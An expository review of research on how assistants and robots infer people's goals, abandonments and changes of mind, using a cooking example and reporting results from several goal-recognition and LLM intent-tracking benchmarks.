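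For each explanation of the person's behaviour, the recogniser marks the soup as abandoned when the probability falls below a chosen threshold, and removes the soup's steps from the pending actions. The overall probability of abandonment is the share of the total probability that belongs to explanations with the soup marked as abandoned.

The test handles simmering sensibly. While the cook can do nothing for the soup, m is zero, so those steps don't count against the soup. The test works less well for a cook who likes to finish the salad before going back to the soup, because the test assumes the cook chooses at random.

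The formula also leaves out how often people abandon soup, so a threshold of 3% doesn't mean a 97% chance that the cook has given up. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the cook had given up by the time the soup actions stopped, and that a cook who has given up does nothing more for the soup. If half of the pending actions serve the soup, five actions without a soup step raise the probability of abandonment to 63%.

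### How much wandering to allow

In *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) assume that the observer already knows the goal, because one agent has promised another to achieve it. In the kitchen, the cook would have said that they were making soup. An action counts as wasted if it increases the estimated distance to the goal and would not lead to the next landmark on the way to it. The observer declares the goal abandoned when wasted actions exceed a fraction θ of all actions so far. The paper describes θ as a measure of the observer's "patience".

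Two of their examples show the effect of the setting θ. In the first, a truck carrying a parcel makes two needless stops and then drives to the right address. With θ = 0, the observer decides that the truck has abandoned the delivery, although only unloading remains. In the second, a plane wastes two of its nine actions on a pointless return flight. With θ = 0.3, the observer allows up to 2.7 wasted actions, so it correctly expects the plane to deliver.

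Because θ is a fraction, the observer tolerates more wasted actions as the task goes on. At θ = 0.1, a cook who has taken nine useful actions triggers the alarm on the second wasted one, but a cook who has taken 27 triggers it only on the fourth. A fixed-goal filter has a similar weakness.

Pereira and colleagues tested the method on eight standard planning domains. Averaged over the domains, 95% of the alarms were correct at θ = 0, and the observer detected 95% of the abandonments. At θ = 0.1, every alarm was correct, but the observer detected only 82.5% of the abandonments. The samples were small, with ten problems for each domain and threshold, so a single missed case could lower a domain's detection rate by about 20 percentage points. The agents that abandoned a goal in these tests then pursued another, which counts as switching in the table above. Their new actions gave the observer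 more evidence than it would get from a cook who simply stops.

The method also counts a goal as abandoned if it becomes unreachable, for example because the cook has poured the only carton of stock down the sink. That makes sense if the observer only needs to know whether the soup will arrive. But losing the stock is weak evidence that the cook no longer wants to make soup, just as wasting the key in the earlier maze was no sign that the agent had stopped wanting the red gem.

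### Two goals at once

Most recognisers assume that a person has one goal at a time, so a cook who alternates between making soup and salad appears to keep changing goals. An assistant could treat every combination of dishes as a separate candidate goal, but the number of combinations doubles with each added dish and exceeds a billion for 30 dishes.

Dann, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*, avoid this by scoring each goal separately and then keeping all the goals that score well. For each goal, they train a policy that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An action's penalty under a goal is −log(the probability that the goal's policy gives it), so surprising actions get large penalties. The recogniser averages these penalties with more weight on recent actions:

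k(now) = η × k(before) + (1 − η) × the latest penalty

A small correction stops the average from being too low at the start. With η = 0.95, an action's weight halves after about 14 steps. The recogniser then keeps every goal whose average is within δ of the lowest. Dann and colleagues set δ to 2.5, which is generous because a goal stays on the list even if the person's actions are typically about 12 times less probable under it than under the best-fitting goal.

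They tested this in Craft World, a simple game in which agents gather materials and make things. One agent used the recogniser to anticipate what another agent would do. Depending on the scenario, it tried to help that agent, obstruct it, or just do well itself. With one point equal to one finished item, it scored an average of 0.79 points more across 40 combinations of scenario and partner than a similar agent that ignored its partner, and only 0.20 points less than one that knew its partner's goals from the start.

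The recogniser could be useful without being entirely right. In one scenario, the partner was making sticks, which were not on the recogniser's list of possible goals. The list did include planks, which also require wood, so the recogniser could still predict that the partner would compete for wood.

Dann and colleagues acknowledge that goals are harder to recognise when a person pursues them strictly one after the other. In one example, an agent wants to make an axe, a bridge and a bed. It starts by collecting iron, which only the axe and the bridge need, so the recogniser rates the bed as a very unlikely goal. The bed becomes more plausible again when the agent moves on to collecting wood. Similarly, a cook who plans to make salad after the soup may do nothing for the salad at first, and no method that relies only on actions could detect the plan at that stage.

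### Which past actions still count

Once an assistant notices that a person has changed goal, it has to decide what to do with the evidence from before the change. If it discards all of that evidence, it loses information such as the fact that the vegetables are already chopped. A designer can set a filter's transition probabilities to favour salad over a smoothie when this is so, but has to anticipate each such case.

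Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a cooking robot to notice when a person has changed goal. They also describe a building site where a robot brings water and mixes cement for a mason laying bricks. Rain drives the crew indoors to put up drywall. The water is still useful for rinsing tools, but more mortar would be wasted, and the site is too noisy for the mason to tell the robot that the task has changed.

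The robot has a list of all the possible recipes and a policy bank, a stored collection of many of the ways to make each one. It tracks the person's goal as follows:

1. **Keep several versions of the past.** The robot stores up to three lists, each containing some of the person's past actions. Each list is a guess about which actions serve the current goal. When the person does something new, the robot adds it to every list.
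2. **Check the lists against the policy bank.** A list passes if a single stored way of making one recipe includes all its actions, in any order.
3. **Declare a switch if no list passes.** If at least one does, the robot assumes that the goal is the same as before.
4. **Rebuild the lists after a switch.** The robot goes back to everything the person has done and looks for subsets that fit a recipe together with the new action. It tries longer subsets first and drops the least general actions first. An action is more general if it appears in more recipes.

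Suppose the cook has washed and chopped vegetables, poured stock into a pot and turned on the stove, and now tears some lettuce. No recipe includes all five actions, so the robot concludes that the cook has changed goal. Pouring stock and turning on the stove each appear only in the soup recipe, so the robot removes them first. Washing, chopping and tearing lettuce all fit salad, so the robot keeps these three as the initial list of actions for the new goal. It then infers that the cook is making salad and that the vegetables are ready.

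The ordering by generality saves time because 14 past actions have 16,384 possible subsets, most of which are not worth checking.

This test responds faster than a filter. One handful of lettuce is enough to trigger a switch, however long the cook has been making soup. It is also easy to trigger by accident, so if the lettuce was only a garnish, the robot would help with a salad for a turn. If the cook then went back to the soup, the lists containing lettuce would fail, and the robot could drop the lettuce and recover the whole soup sequence.

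The robot can't detect a switch while the cook's actions fit both dishes. If the cook decides to make salad and then chops another carrot, the actions so far still fit soup. The robot may go on heating the stock until the cook does something that isn't part of making soup.

The lists also record the person's actions without their results. If the cook has already tipped the chopped vegetables into the stock, the chopping still passes the check for salad, even though the cook would need new vegetables to make one. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments, because Ghose and colleagues assume that ingredients never run out and that one ingredient can go into several containers.

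### Making the next move informative

A robot can get evidence of the person's goal sooner by choosing its own actions carefully. Ghose and colleagues call an action "differentiating" if it serves only a few of the remaining goals, so that seeing the person do it rules out the others. Their robot tries to leave these actions to the person.

For each remaining goal, it gives an action 1 if the action helps and 0 if it doesn't, and then adds up the values. If the cook has only prepared vegetables, soup and salad both remain:

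| Action | Soup | Salad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a bowl | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fetch the salt | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pour stock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Make dressing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch the blender | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot prefers actions with high totals, so it fetches the bowl and the salt, which are useful for either dish. The cook then has nothing left to do except pour the stock or make the dressing, and either action reveals the goal.

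To choose a move, the robot simulates sequences in which it and the person take turns. The score of a sequence is the sum of the totals for the robot's moves. It leaves out the person's moves because including them would make the robot favour futures in which the person does the uninformative jobs. The robot looks three moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each point. If it has three lists of past actions, it plans from each one and adds together the scores of any sequence that comes up for more than one list. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again after the person responds. Planning takes two to five seconds per action on a powerful graphics card.

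Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) also found benefits from an active observer. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, an observer in a grid world planned its moves to gather information about another agent's goal, and it did significantly better than passive recognition. A kitchen assistant is less free to choose moves for the information they provide, because the cook also expects it to be useful. Ghose and colleagues' method works well here because its informative moves are the ones most likely to help.

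But the approach relies on the rule that nobody repeats an action. In a real kitchen, a cook whose bowl and salt are ready can chop another carrot without revealing anything about their goal.

### From a smoothie to a parfait

Ghose and colleagues tried their method on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook started making a berry smoothie. Once the berries were out and the blender was on, the robot fetched yogurt and a glass. Both are used for a smoothie, but also for a fruit parfait, a layered dessert served in a glass.

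The cook then put the yogurt into the glass instead of the blender. This showed the robot which recipe the cook wanted, which fetching the yogurt had not done. By the method's rules, turning on the blender no longer fits, but the berries still do. The robot detected the switch and helped with the parfait by fetching oatmeal and adding fruit.

The researcher repeated the session with a robot that used Jain and Argall's recursive Bayesian filter, adapted to cooking. The cook began with the same actions and switched goals at the same moment and in the same way. This robot recognised that the cook was making a smoothie, but after the switch it had difficulty inferring the new goal, a parfait, until the last step.

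A single demonstration by someone who knows how the robot works can show only that the method runs on real hardware. The scoring was also lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if the true recipe was among the robot's top three. The cook said each action aloud, and software matched it to one the robot knew, so the robot didn't have to recognise actions from video.

### What the simulations tested

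Most of the evidence comes from simulated cooks. Ghose and colleagues used 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. A cook could start on any of the 30 and switch to any of the other 29, which gives 870 ordered pairs. They averaged the results over all the pairs and three trials, for three types of cook:

- one who never changes goal
- one who changes goal once, at a random point, and makes no mistakes
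- one who changes goal once and has a 10% chance of a mistake at each step.

The robot estimated the probability of each recipe using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Ghose and colleagues trained it on 10,000 action sequences for each recipe, and it correctly identified the recipe for 86.8% of sequences that were not in the training data.

They compared the method with three others. The robot using the recursive Bayesian filter allows for changes of goal but only observes the person. The other two robots act to find out the person's goal but assume that it is fixed. One steers the person towards situations where their choice will reveal their goal, and the other chooses actions mainly for the information it expects to gain.

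When the cook never changed goal, the new method and the filter both made their last wrong guess about halfway through, earlier than the other two methods. When the cook did change goal, the new method found the new recipe soon after the switch, made its last wrong guess earlier than the others and was right for more of the session. It also added few unnecessary steps. The time of the last wrong guess is a more reliable measure of recovery than the time of the first correct one, because a robot can guess the new recipe by luck and then guess wrong again.

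These results held for the cook who made mistakes, even though a mistake can trigger a false switch. A session without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average, so the cook had about 14 turns. At a 10% error rate, roughly three quarters of sessions that long would include at least one mistake. The robot's ability to recover discarded actions may explain why mistakes did less damage than the strict consistency test would suggest.

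The comparison with the filter doesn't isolate that ability, because the robots also chose their actions differently. The new robot tried to draw out informative moves from the person, while the filter's robot picked the action most similar to the person's last one. Some of the new robot's advantage may therefore have come from better evidence, and pairing the filter with the new robot's way of choosing actions might have narrowed the gap.

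The simulated kitchen also left out most of the reasons a cook might open the fridge. The cook and the robot took turns and neither could wait, so there were no interruptions, and the cook could not give up. Each cook switched goals at most once, so none alternated between two dishes. Ghose and colleagues set this limit to keep the trials comparable, and the method can handle more switches. But the experiments cover only switches and mistakes, and a robot that treats every inconsistency as a switch would probably do worse with a cook who stops to pour a child some milk.

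The method also needs a complete list of goals. If the cook takes out yeast to make bread and no recipe on the list uses yeast, the robot can't explain the action even if it discards every earlier one.

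## Using language and inferring goals that nobody listed in advance

Suppose the cook is baking bread, and the assistant's candidate goals are still soup, salad and smoothie. Bayes' rule makes the beliefs add up to one, so the assistant has to divide all its belief among three dishes that the cook isn't making. Most of it goes to the dish that best fits the cook's actions, even if the fit is poor.

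Say the cook measures some salt, runs warm water into a jug and takes out a large spoon. A cook making soup would do each of these things with probability 0.02, and a cook making either of the other dishes would do each with probability 0.004. Starting from equal priors, the three actions raise the belief in soup to 98%, even though the probability that a cook making soup would do all three is only eight in a million. The 98% doesn't reflect that low probability, because Bayes' rule rescales the candidates' probabilities to sum to one and so compares the candidates only with one another.

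Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that methods that track uncertainty over a fixed list of hypotheses don't detect when all of them are wrong. In one of their examples, a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee can only represent preferences about how close the mug should be to the table. When a person pushes the arm to keep the mug upright, the robot treats the pushes as evidence about height, and its movements begin to oscillate. Most goal recognisers can fail in the same way because, according to Elhadad and colleagues, the standard formulation still assumes a known, closed set of goals.

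### Noticing that nothing fits

One partial remedy is to add an "other" hypothesis to the list. Because "other" doesn't specify a plan, the designer has to invent a likelihood for it, for example by treating every available action as equally probable. If 20 actions are available, each has a probability of 0.05. With a prior of 0.05 for "other" and the rest split evenly among the dishes, the same three actions raise "other" to 71% and leave soup at 29%. This result gives the assistant a reason to stop helping with soup but doesn't indicate what to help with instead. The default formula in Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's mission tracker served a similar purpose.

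Another remedy is to check how surprising the behaviour is under every candidate goal. The rationality parameter β is a convenient measure of this, because behaviour that serves none of the candidate goals looks random. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, recorded 16 people walking to two places and then back to where they had started. They replayed the walks to a simulated drone that had the first two places as candidate goals, but not the starting point. As people walked back, the drone's estimate of β fell and its predictions of their paths spread out. It kept about as far from people as drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10 did, and finished several seconds sooner. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) also infers the goal and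 β together, and allows both to change over time.

Estimating β helped with the coffee mug too. The pushes were an inefficient way to change the mug's height, so Bobu and colleagues' robot inferred a low β and largely ignored them. It still didn't learn that the person wanted the mug upright. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, acknowledges that an ideal robot would also identify what its model lacks.

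The check can also miss the problem. A cook making a vegetable curry may chop vegetables and heat stock just as they would for soup. Until the spices come out, nothing looks surprising, and the assistant can be very confident in the wrong goal. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise in the person's behaviour, especially if its list of hypotheses is rich enough to explain most behaviour fairly well.

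### Letting the scene suggest goals

To recover the true goal, the assistant has to come up with candidates of its own. People do this easily. A packet of yeast on the counter suggests bread or pizza, and a greased loaf tin then makes pizza unlikely. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models this as two processes, one that generates possible goals from cues in the scene and one that weighs them by inverse planning.

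They used a version of Block Words in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters. The blocks in one round could spell between 145 and 807 words, but the model considers only a few at a time. After each move, it adds new ones in two steps:

1. **Propose new words.** It usually takes the partial word in the tower that the person has just added to, and completes it using statistics about which letters tend to follow one another.
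2. **Weigh them.** For each new word, it simulates how someone would have planned from the first move, and calculates how well this explains all the moves so far. It divides the result by the probability of proposing that word, so that a word gets no extra credit for coming to mind easily.

It then reweights its older words and resamples the collection, as SIPS does, but new goals can enter at every step.

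In one example, the person puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", which suggests "pink". They then put "t" on top of "p". The tower still reads "ink", so the letter statistics still suggest "pink". But someone spelling "pink" would now have to take the "t" off to use the "p". The planning model therefore gives a low probability to someone with that goal putting the "t" there, and "pink" is no longer a likely goal.

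The researchers showed 100 people eight rounds each. At several points in each round, people could type new guesses and delete old ones. The table compares their guesses with those of three models, using a measure of overlap that is 1 when two sets of guesses match perfectly.

| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Other people | 0.44 |
| Proposals weighed by inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
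| Inverse planning over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |

The differences between the models are small, and the researchers tuned the models' settings to increase this overlap. Rounds designed to distinguish the models are more informative. In rounds like the "pink" example, both people and the combined model were much more accurate than proposals alone, which suggests that people test their ideas against the other person's actions. In "garden path" rounds, the first moves hinted at the wrong word. People and the combined model both stuck with guesses such as "atom" and "custom" for too long, whereas a model that considers every word from the start should avoid this.

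The version that best matched people kept only two words at a time, but an assistant doesn't need to copy that limit. With ten words, the combined model gave the true word an average probability of 18% over a round, compared with 15% for two words. It was about as accurate as the model that considered every word and used a fraction of the computation.

Still, all these words came from a dictionary, and there is no complete list of the dishes a person might cook. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply the missing statistics about which subgoals go together.

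### What a request adds to a movement

The cook can also narrow down the possibilities by talking. An assistant can treat speech as another observation, with its own likelihood: how probable is it that someone with this goal would say these words? If speech and movement are independent once the goal is known, the two likelihoods multiply:

P(goal | movement, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(movement | goal) × P(words | goal)

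Suppose the cook says "Can you get the tomatoes?" and walks to the corner of the kitchen that has both the stove and the blender. The three dishes have equal prior probabilities.

| | Soup | Salad | Smoothie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of the request | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood of the movement | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Belief from the request alone | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| Belief from the movement alone | 47% | 6% | 47% |
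| Belief from both | 84% | 10% | 6% |

Neither clue alone distinguishes soup from the next most likely goal, but together they make soup clearly the most likely. They also show that the request was for tinned tomatoes, because those are right for soup.

Cooperative Language-guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS), a system that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built in 2024, applies this idea to longer tasks. It assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and that an instruction is a short summary of part of that plan. For each possible plan, CLIPS lists the important actions coming up, and treats small random subsets of them as commands the person might have in mind. A language model that has seen a few examples of commands and their wording then estimates how likely each command would be to produce the person's actual words:

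P(words | plan) = the sum, over every possible command, of P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

CLIPS leaves the assistant's own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that the person's goal required no help.

In one test, the person asked for "the red key" in a maze that contained three red keys. CLIPS used the person's movements to work out which gem they were after, and therefore which key they meant. In another, the person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetched both. The researchers wrote 30 problems for the maze and 25 for a simulated household, where the goals were tasks such as setting a table. The results table shows the average probability given to the true goal.

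| | Maze | Household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images | 0.29 | – |
| Human observers | 0.67 | – |

Since the maze had four gems, guessing would score 0.25. Actions alone did little better, partly because the researchers chose situations in which movement and speech were each ambiguous. The scores therefore show how much combining them can help, but may overstate the benefit in ordinary work. GPT-4V saw only the final frame of each scene, and its score is a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

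CLIPS can handle loose instructions, but it can't infer a goal that is missing from the designer's list. It goes through every goal and plan on that list, which its creators acknowledge would not work with a large number of them.

### Goals written as sentences

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) presents GOOD, a method that infers a person's goals from conversation without a list prepared by the designer. GOOD stores each candidate goal as a sentence, such as "I want cocoa", and changes the set of candidates as the conversation goes on. To calculate a goal's likelihood, it prompts a language model to role-play a person who has that goal, then measures the probability the model assigns to the person's actual words.

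GOOD also includes an "other" hypothesis, which its list of goals calls the "Unspecified Goal". For this entry, GOOD prompts the model to role-play a person without giving it a goal. Suppose the list also contains cocoa and noodles, and the person asks for "something refreshing". That request is more probable from a person in general than from someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the Unspecified Goal scores highest. GOOD then prompts a language model for new goals and scores the list again. It drops a goal that stays in last place for several rounds, or that a language model labels irrelevant or unsafe.

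Ma and colleagues first tested the scoring alone, on multiple-choice questions. They reworded each of five answers in four ways to make 20 goals, then checked whether the scoring matched the correct answer's wording to one of its paraphrases. It did so 94.4% of the time with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and 93.2% when the list also included the unspecified goal. The larger 70B version did worse, at 88.3% and 86.4%. This was an easy test of goal inference, because the true goal was always on the list and the evidence was nearly a restatement of it.

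GOOD then shopped for groceries and controlled a simulated household robot, while another language model played the person. Human raters scored the shopping baskets and robot actions. GOOD did significantly better than a version that kept a list of goals but simply asked a language model which was most likely, but not significantly better than a version that kept no list and acted on the whole conversation. With only 13 and 19 sets of ratings, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives little reason to think that writing goals down helps unless the assistant also weighs them well.

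### Words and actions in a real task

GOOD updates its beliefs from conversation alone. BALI, the system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), also uses the person's actions. If a cook asks for "a quick Italian dinner" and starts boiling water, a language model sums up the session so far in one sentence, lists dishes that fit both the request and the actions, and scores each one. The robot then looks a few moves ahead and prefers actions that suit several of the likely dishes. It can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption.

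The researchers ran 967 simulated sessions. Each simulated cook followed one of 30 recipes that the robot had not seen, and gave the robot two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The cooks made no mistakes, so the robot caused every unnecessary step.

| Method | Top guess correct | Correct dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small language model alone | 56% | 87% | 13.1 |
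| Large language model alone | 45% | 75% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 50% | 87% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 79% | 99% | 3.1 |

When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was barely more accurate than GOOD's, but BALI took about a third as many unnecessary steps. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the right dish among the leading candidates and planning for several of them, whereas GOOD's robot chose each action to suit its single most likely goal. Most of the improvement in the top guess came from asking questions, about two per session.

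One result is hard to reconcile with the table. With questions, the last wrong guess reportedly came 6–7% of the way through a session, but if the top guess was right only 75–79% of the time, some wrong guesses must have come later. The 6–7% figure may refer to the top three guesses.

The paper also shows that BALI does worse without a list of possible goals. When it asked no questions, giving it the 30 recipes reduced unnecessary steps from 4.9 to 1.9. Adding many ways of making each dish and a classifier trained on them reduced the figure to 0.12. A kitchen assistant that knows what its cook usually makes should start with those dishes and propose new ones only when the usual ones no longer fit what the cook is doing.

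Three people from the research group also cooked with a physical robot, which took 12–14 seconds to choose each action. When one of them asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, the robot started blending before all the ingredients were there. In all the experiments, the group assumed that the cook's final goal stayed the same. The group's earlier robot can follow a change of mind, but only between recipes it already has.

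### Proposing goals and judging them

In these systems, language models propose possible goals and sometimes also judge them. If a model leaves out the right goal, no later step can choose it. A model that also judges the goals can pick the wrong one even when the right one is among those proposed.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested generating candidate goals and judging between them on 30 multiple-choice questions. This later version of GOOD has a language model compare goals two at a time and counts the wins. When the true goal was on the list, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely goal, or for a probability for each one, succeeded 56–63% of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates from the question, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, and the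 other methods scored between 27% and 37%. The second task was also harder because the answer options were removed. Even so, pairwise comparison had no advantage over the other methods once the candidates were unreliable.

Gusmão and colleagues examined the models' explanations in their test of listed goals and found several kinds of judging error. GPT-4o's explanations often named a relevant block that its scores didn't reflect, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing steps but settled on a goal too early. In one case, it narrowed the list to four goals, including the right one, and then chose a wrong one. The test may be partly at fault, because the prompt asked for scores before explanations and didn't mention that some actions might be missing. But GPT-OSS-20B's high accuracy with the full plan shows that a language model can judge listed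 goals well under the same conditions. A designer can at least shuffle the order of the goals and ask for the reasoning first.

Inverse planning is a more reliable way to evaluate proposed goals when the assistant has a good model of the task. It would reject "pink" however often that word was guessed from the letters. But it can't score a loaf of bread as a possible goal without a model of how people make bread, and writing such a model for every dish is the kind of work that open-ended inference was meant to avoid.

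In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to supply both the hypotheses and the likelihoods, and a separate program to apply Bayes' rule. This did better than language models alone, even when those models reasoned step by step, and it helped even small models that usually do badly on such tasks. The program combines the evidence consistently, but it can't correct a bad likelihood. If the language model underestimates how often people making bread start with warm water, then each time the cook fills a jug with warm water, the program will rate bread as less likely than it should.

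## Following a user's intent in conversation and computer work

At each turn, a language-model assistant generates its reply from the conversation so far and any files, screenshots or search results in its context. Most of these assistants don't keep a list of candidate goals with a probability for each, so their estimate of what the person wants is implicit in the computation that produces the reply. A designer can ask the model to state the person's goal, but the answer is also generated text, and the model's next action may not match it.

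Suppose the cook plans dinner by chatting with such an assistant. They ask for a soup for four and add that the guests are vegan. A few messages later, they correct the number of guests to six. Then they decide the evening is too hot for soup and ask for a salad. The salad should also be vegan and serve six, although the cook doesn't repeat these requirements. But the context still contains the words "soup" and "four", the assistant's own soup recipe, and a shopping list with stock on it. Only the later messages show that these are out of date, so the model has to work out at each turn which parts still apply.

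### Revealing, revising and switching

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, measured how well models follow a user's intent as it changes. They describe an intent as a task and its details. It can change when the user reveals a detail they hadn't mentioned, revises an earlier one, or switches to a related task that shares some details with the old one.

They started with existing test problems and wrote conversations that led up to them. Suppose that in the original problem, six people will eat two carrots each, carrots come in bags of four, and the task is to work out how many bags to buy. The answer is three. In the longer version, the person might first ask how many carrots four people need at two each, then correct the four to six, then ask for the number of bags instead, and finally mention that a bag holds four. The last message completes the original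 problem, so the original answer still applies. A model that still used four people in its calculation would answer two.

GPT 5.1 split the original problems into tasks and details and invented the earlier versions. In the main test, each type of change happened twice, so a conversation had up to seven messages. The problems came from four standard benchmarks: 200 in school maths, 100 that require a database query, 100 that require searching documents, and 50 that require repairing software. The table shows the percentage of problems each model got right, first with the whole problem in one message and then with the changing conversation.

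| Model | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
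| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The results are clearest in maths. All nine models solved at least 95% of the problems when they saw all the information at once, but each model's score fell by 16 to 22 percentage points when the request changed along the way.

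The zeros for software probably reflect a limit on tool use more than the models' grasp of intent. Models could make up to 100 tool calls per message, and several, including GPT 5.1, used them all, mostly to read and search the code. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, so the software column doesn't compare the models fairly.

They then tested GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 with each type of change separately. Each cell gives GPT 5.1's score followed by GPT 5.5's.

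| Changes | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (one message) | 98 / 99 | 72 / 80 | 49 / 65 | 72 / 86 |
| Two reveals | 97 / 96 | 72 / 76 | 45 / 46 | 50 / 80 |
| Two revisions | 96.5 / 97 | 72 / 77 | 47 / 61 | 62 / 90 |
| Two switches | 87 / 87.5 | 59 / 65 | 45 / 62 | 0 / 82 |
| Two revisions, two switches | 82 / 84.5 | 65 / 68 | 33 / 54 | 0 / 80 |
| Two of each | 82 / 80.5 | 66 / 71 | 34 / 57 | 0 / 80 |

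In maths and database work, switching tasks caused most of the drop in scores. Revealing or revising details lowered scores by at most four points, so spreading a request over several messages is not a serious problem in itself. In search, GPT 5.5 showed a different pattern, dropping from 65% to 46% when details came out gradually but only to 62% after two switches. It may have searched too early, on incomplete information, and then had those results in its context. Small differences in the table mean little, especially for software, where one problem changes the score by two points.

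A model could fail because it misidentifies the current request, or because earlier material interferes with its response even when it identifies the request correctly. To test the first possibility, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the person's current intent after each message of the maths conversations, and had a second model mark the answers. GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time in conversations with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches.

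To test the second explanation, they gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of the current request at every turn of the database conversations. After two switches, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it got the request in a single message. Losing track therefore seems to explain most of the drop. Some of the improvement may also come from clearing up real ambiguity. For example, if a cook asks for a soup that serves six and then switches to a salad, it's unclear whether the salad must also serve six, and a correct summary would settle that.

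Models also did worse when more changes followed a switch. They could often answer the new request straight away, but had trouble combining details from before the switch with updates after it. Harder problems also lowered performance. When the researchers withheld expert hints from the database questions, GPT 5.5's score fell by 3.6% of its value with a single message and by 9% in the changing conversations.

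### Keeping a written record

The simulated people in that study announced every change, with phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention". AgentChangeBench and other earlier benchmarks also told the assistant about each change. In Drift-Bench++, the benchmark from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user may change their mind without saying so. Their first request is also faulty, for example because it omits a requirement or rests on a false assumption. The benchmark covers online shopping and customer service for a retailer and an airline.

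The assistant can ask questions, but each one uses up some of the user's patience, and proposing a wrong answer uses up more. When the user's patience is nearly gone, the assistant has to commit to an answer. A question can also change the user's mind. For instance, a cook who is asked which nuts they want in the salad might decide to leave nuts out.

One of the methods tested, called Memory Ledger, keeps a written record of what the user wants. For the dinner conversation, it might look like this:

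| Current | Still open | Withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salad, six people, vegan | Are nuts all right? | Soup, four people |

After each message or tool result, a language model updates the record. If the new evidence contradicts an entry, the model replaces it and moves the old value to the withdrawn list. The assistant then reads the record and decides what to do next.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two additions. One checks a proposed answer against every entry before the assistant commits to it. The other keeps notes on which questions were useful in earlier tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model. Shopping answers could earn partial credit.

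| Method | Shopping | Retail | Airline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Questions, no record | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Memory Ledger | 56.3 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| Ledger and final check | 56.9 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| Ledger, check and notes | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

Keeping the record added 1.5 to 2.4 points beyond asking questions alone, though the airline scores varied so much between runs that the gain there could be chance. Asking questions had itself added much more in customer service, 18 points for the retailer and nearly 9 for the airline. The benefit of the full set of additions also depended on the model. Across five models and three settings, the full set beat asking questions alone in 14 of 15 cases, all except GPT-5.5 on shopping.

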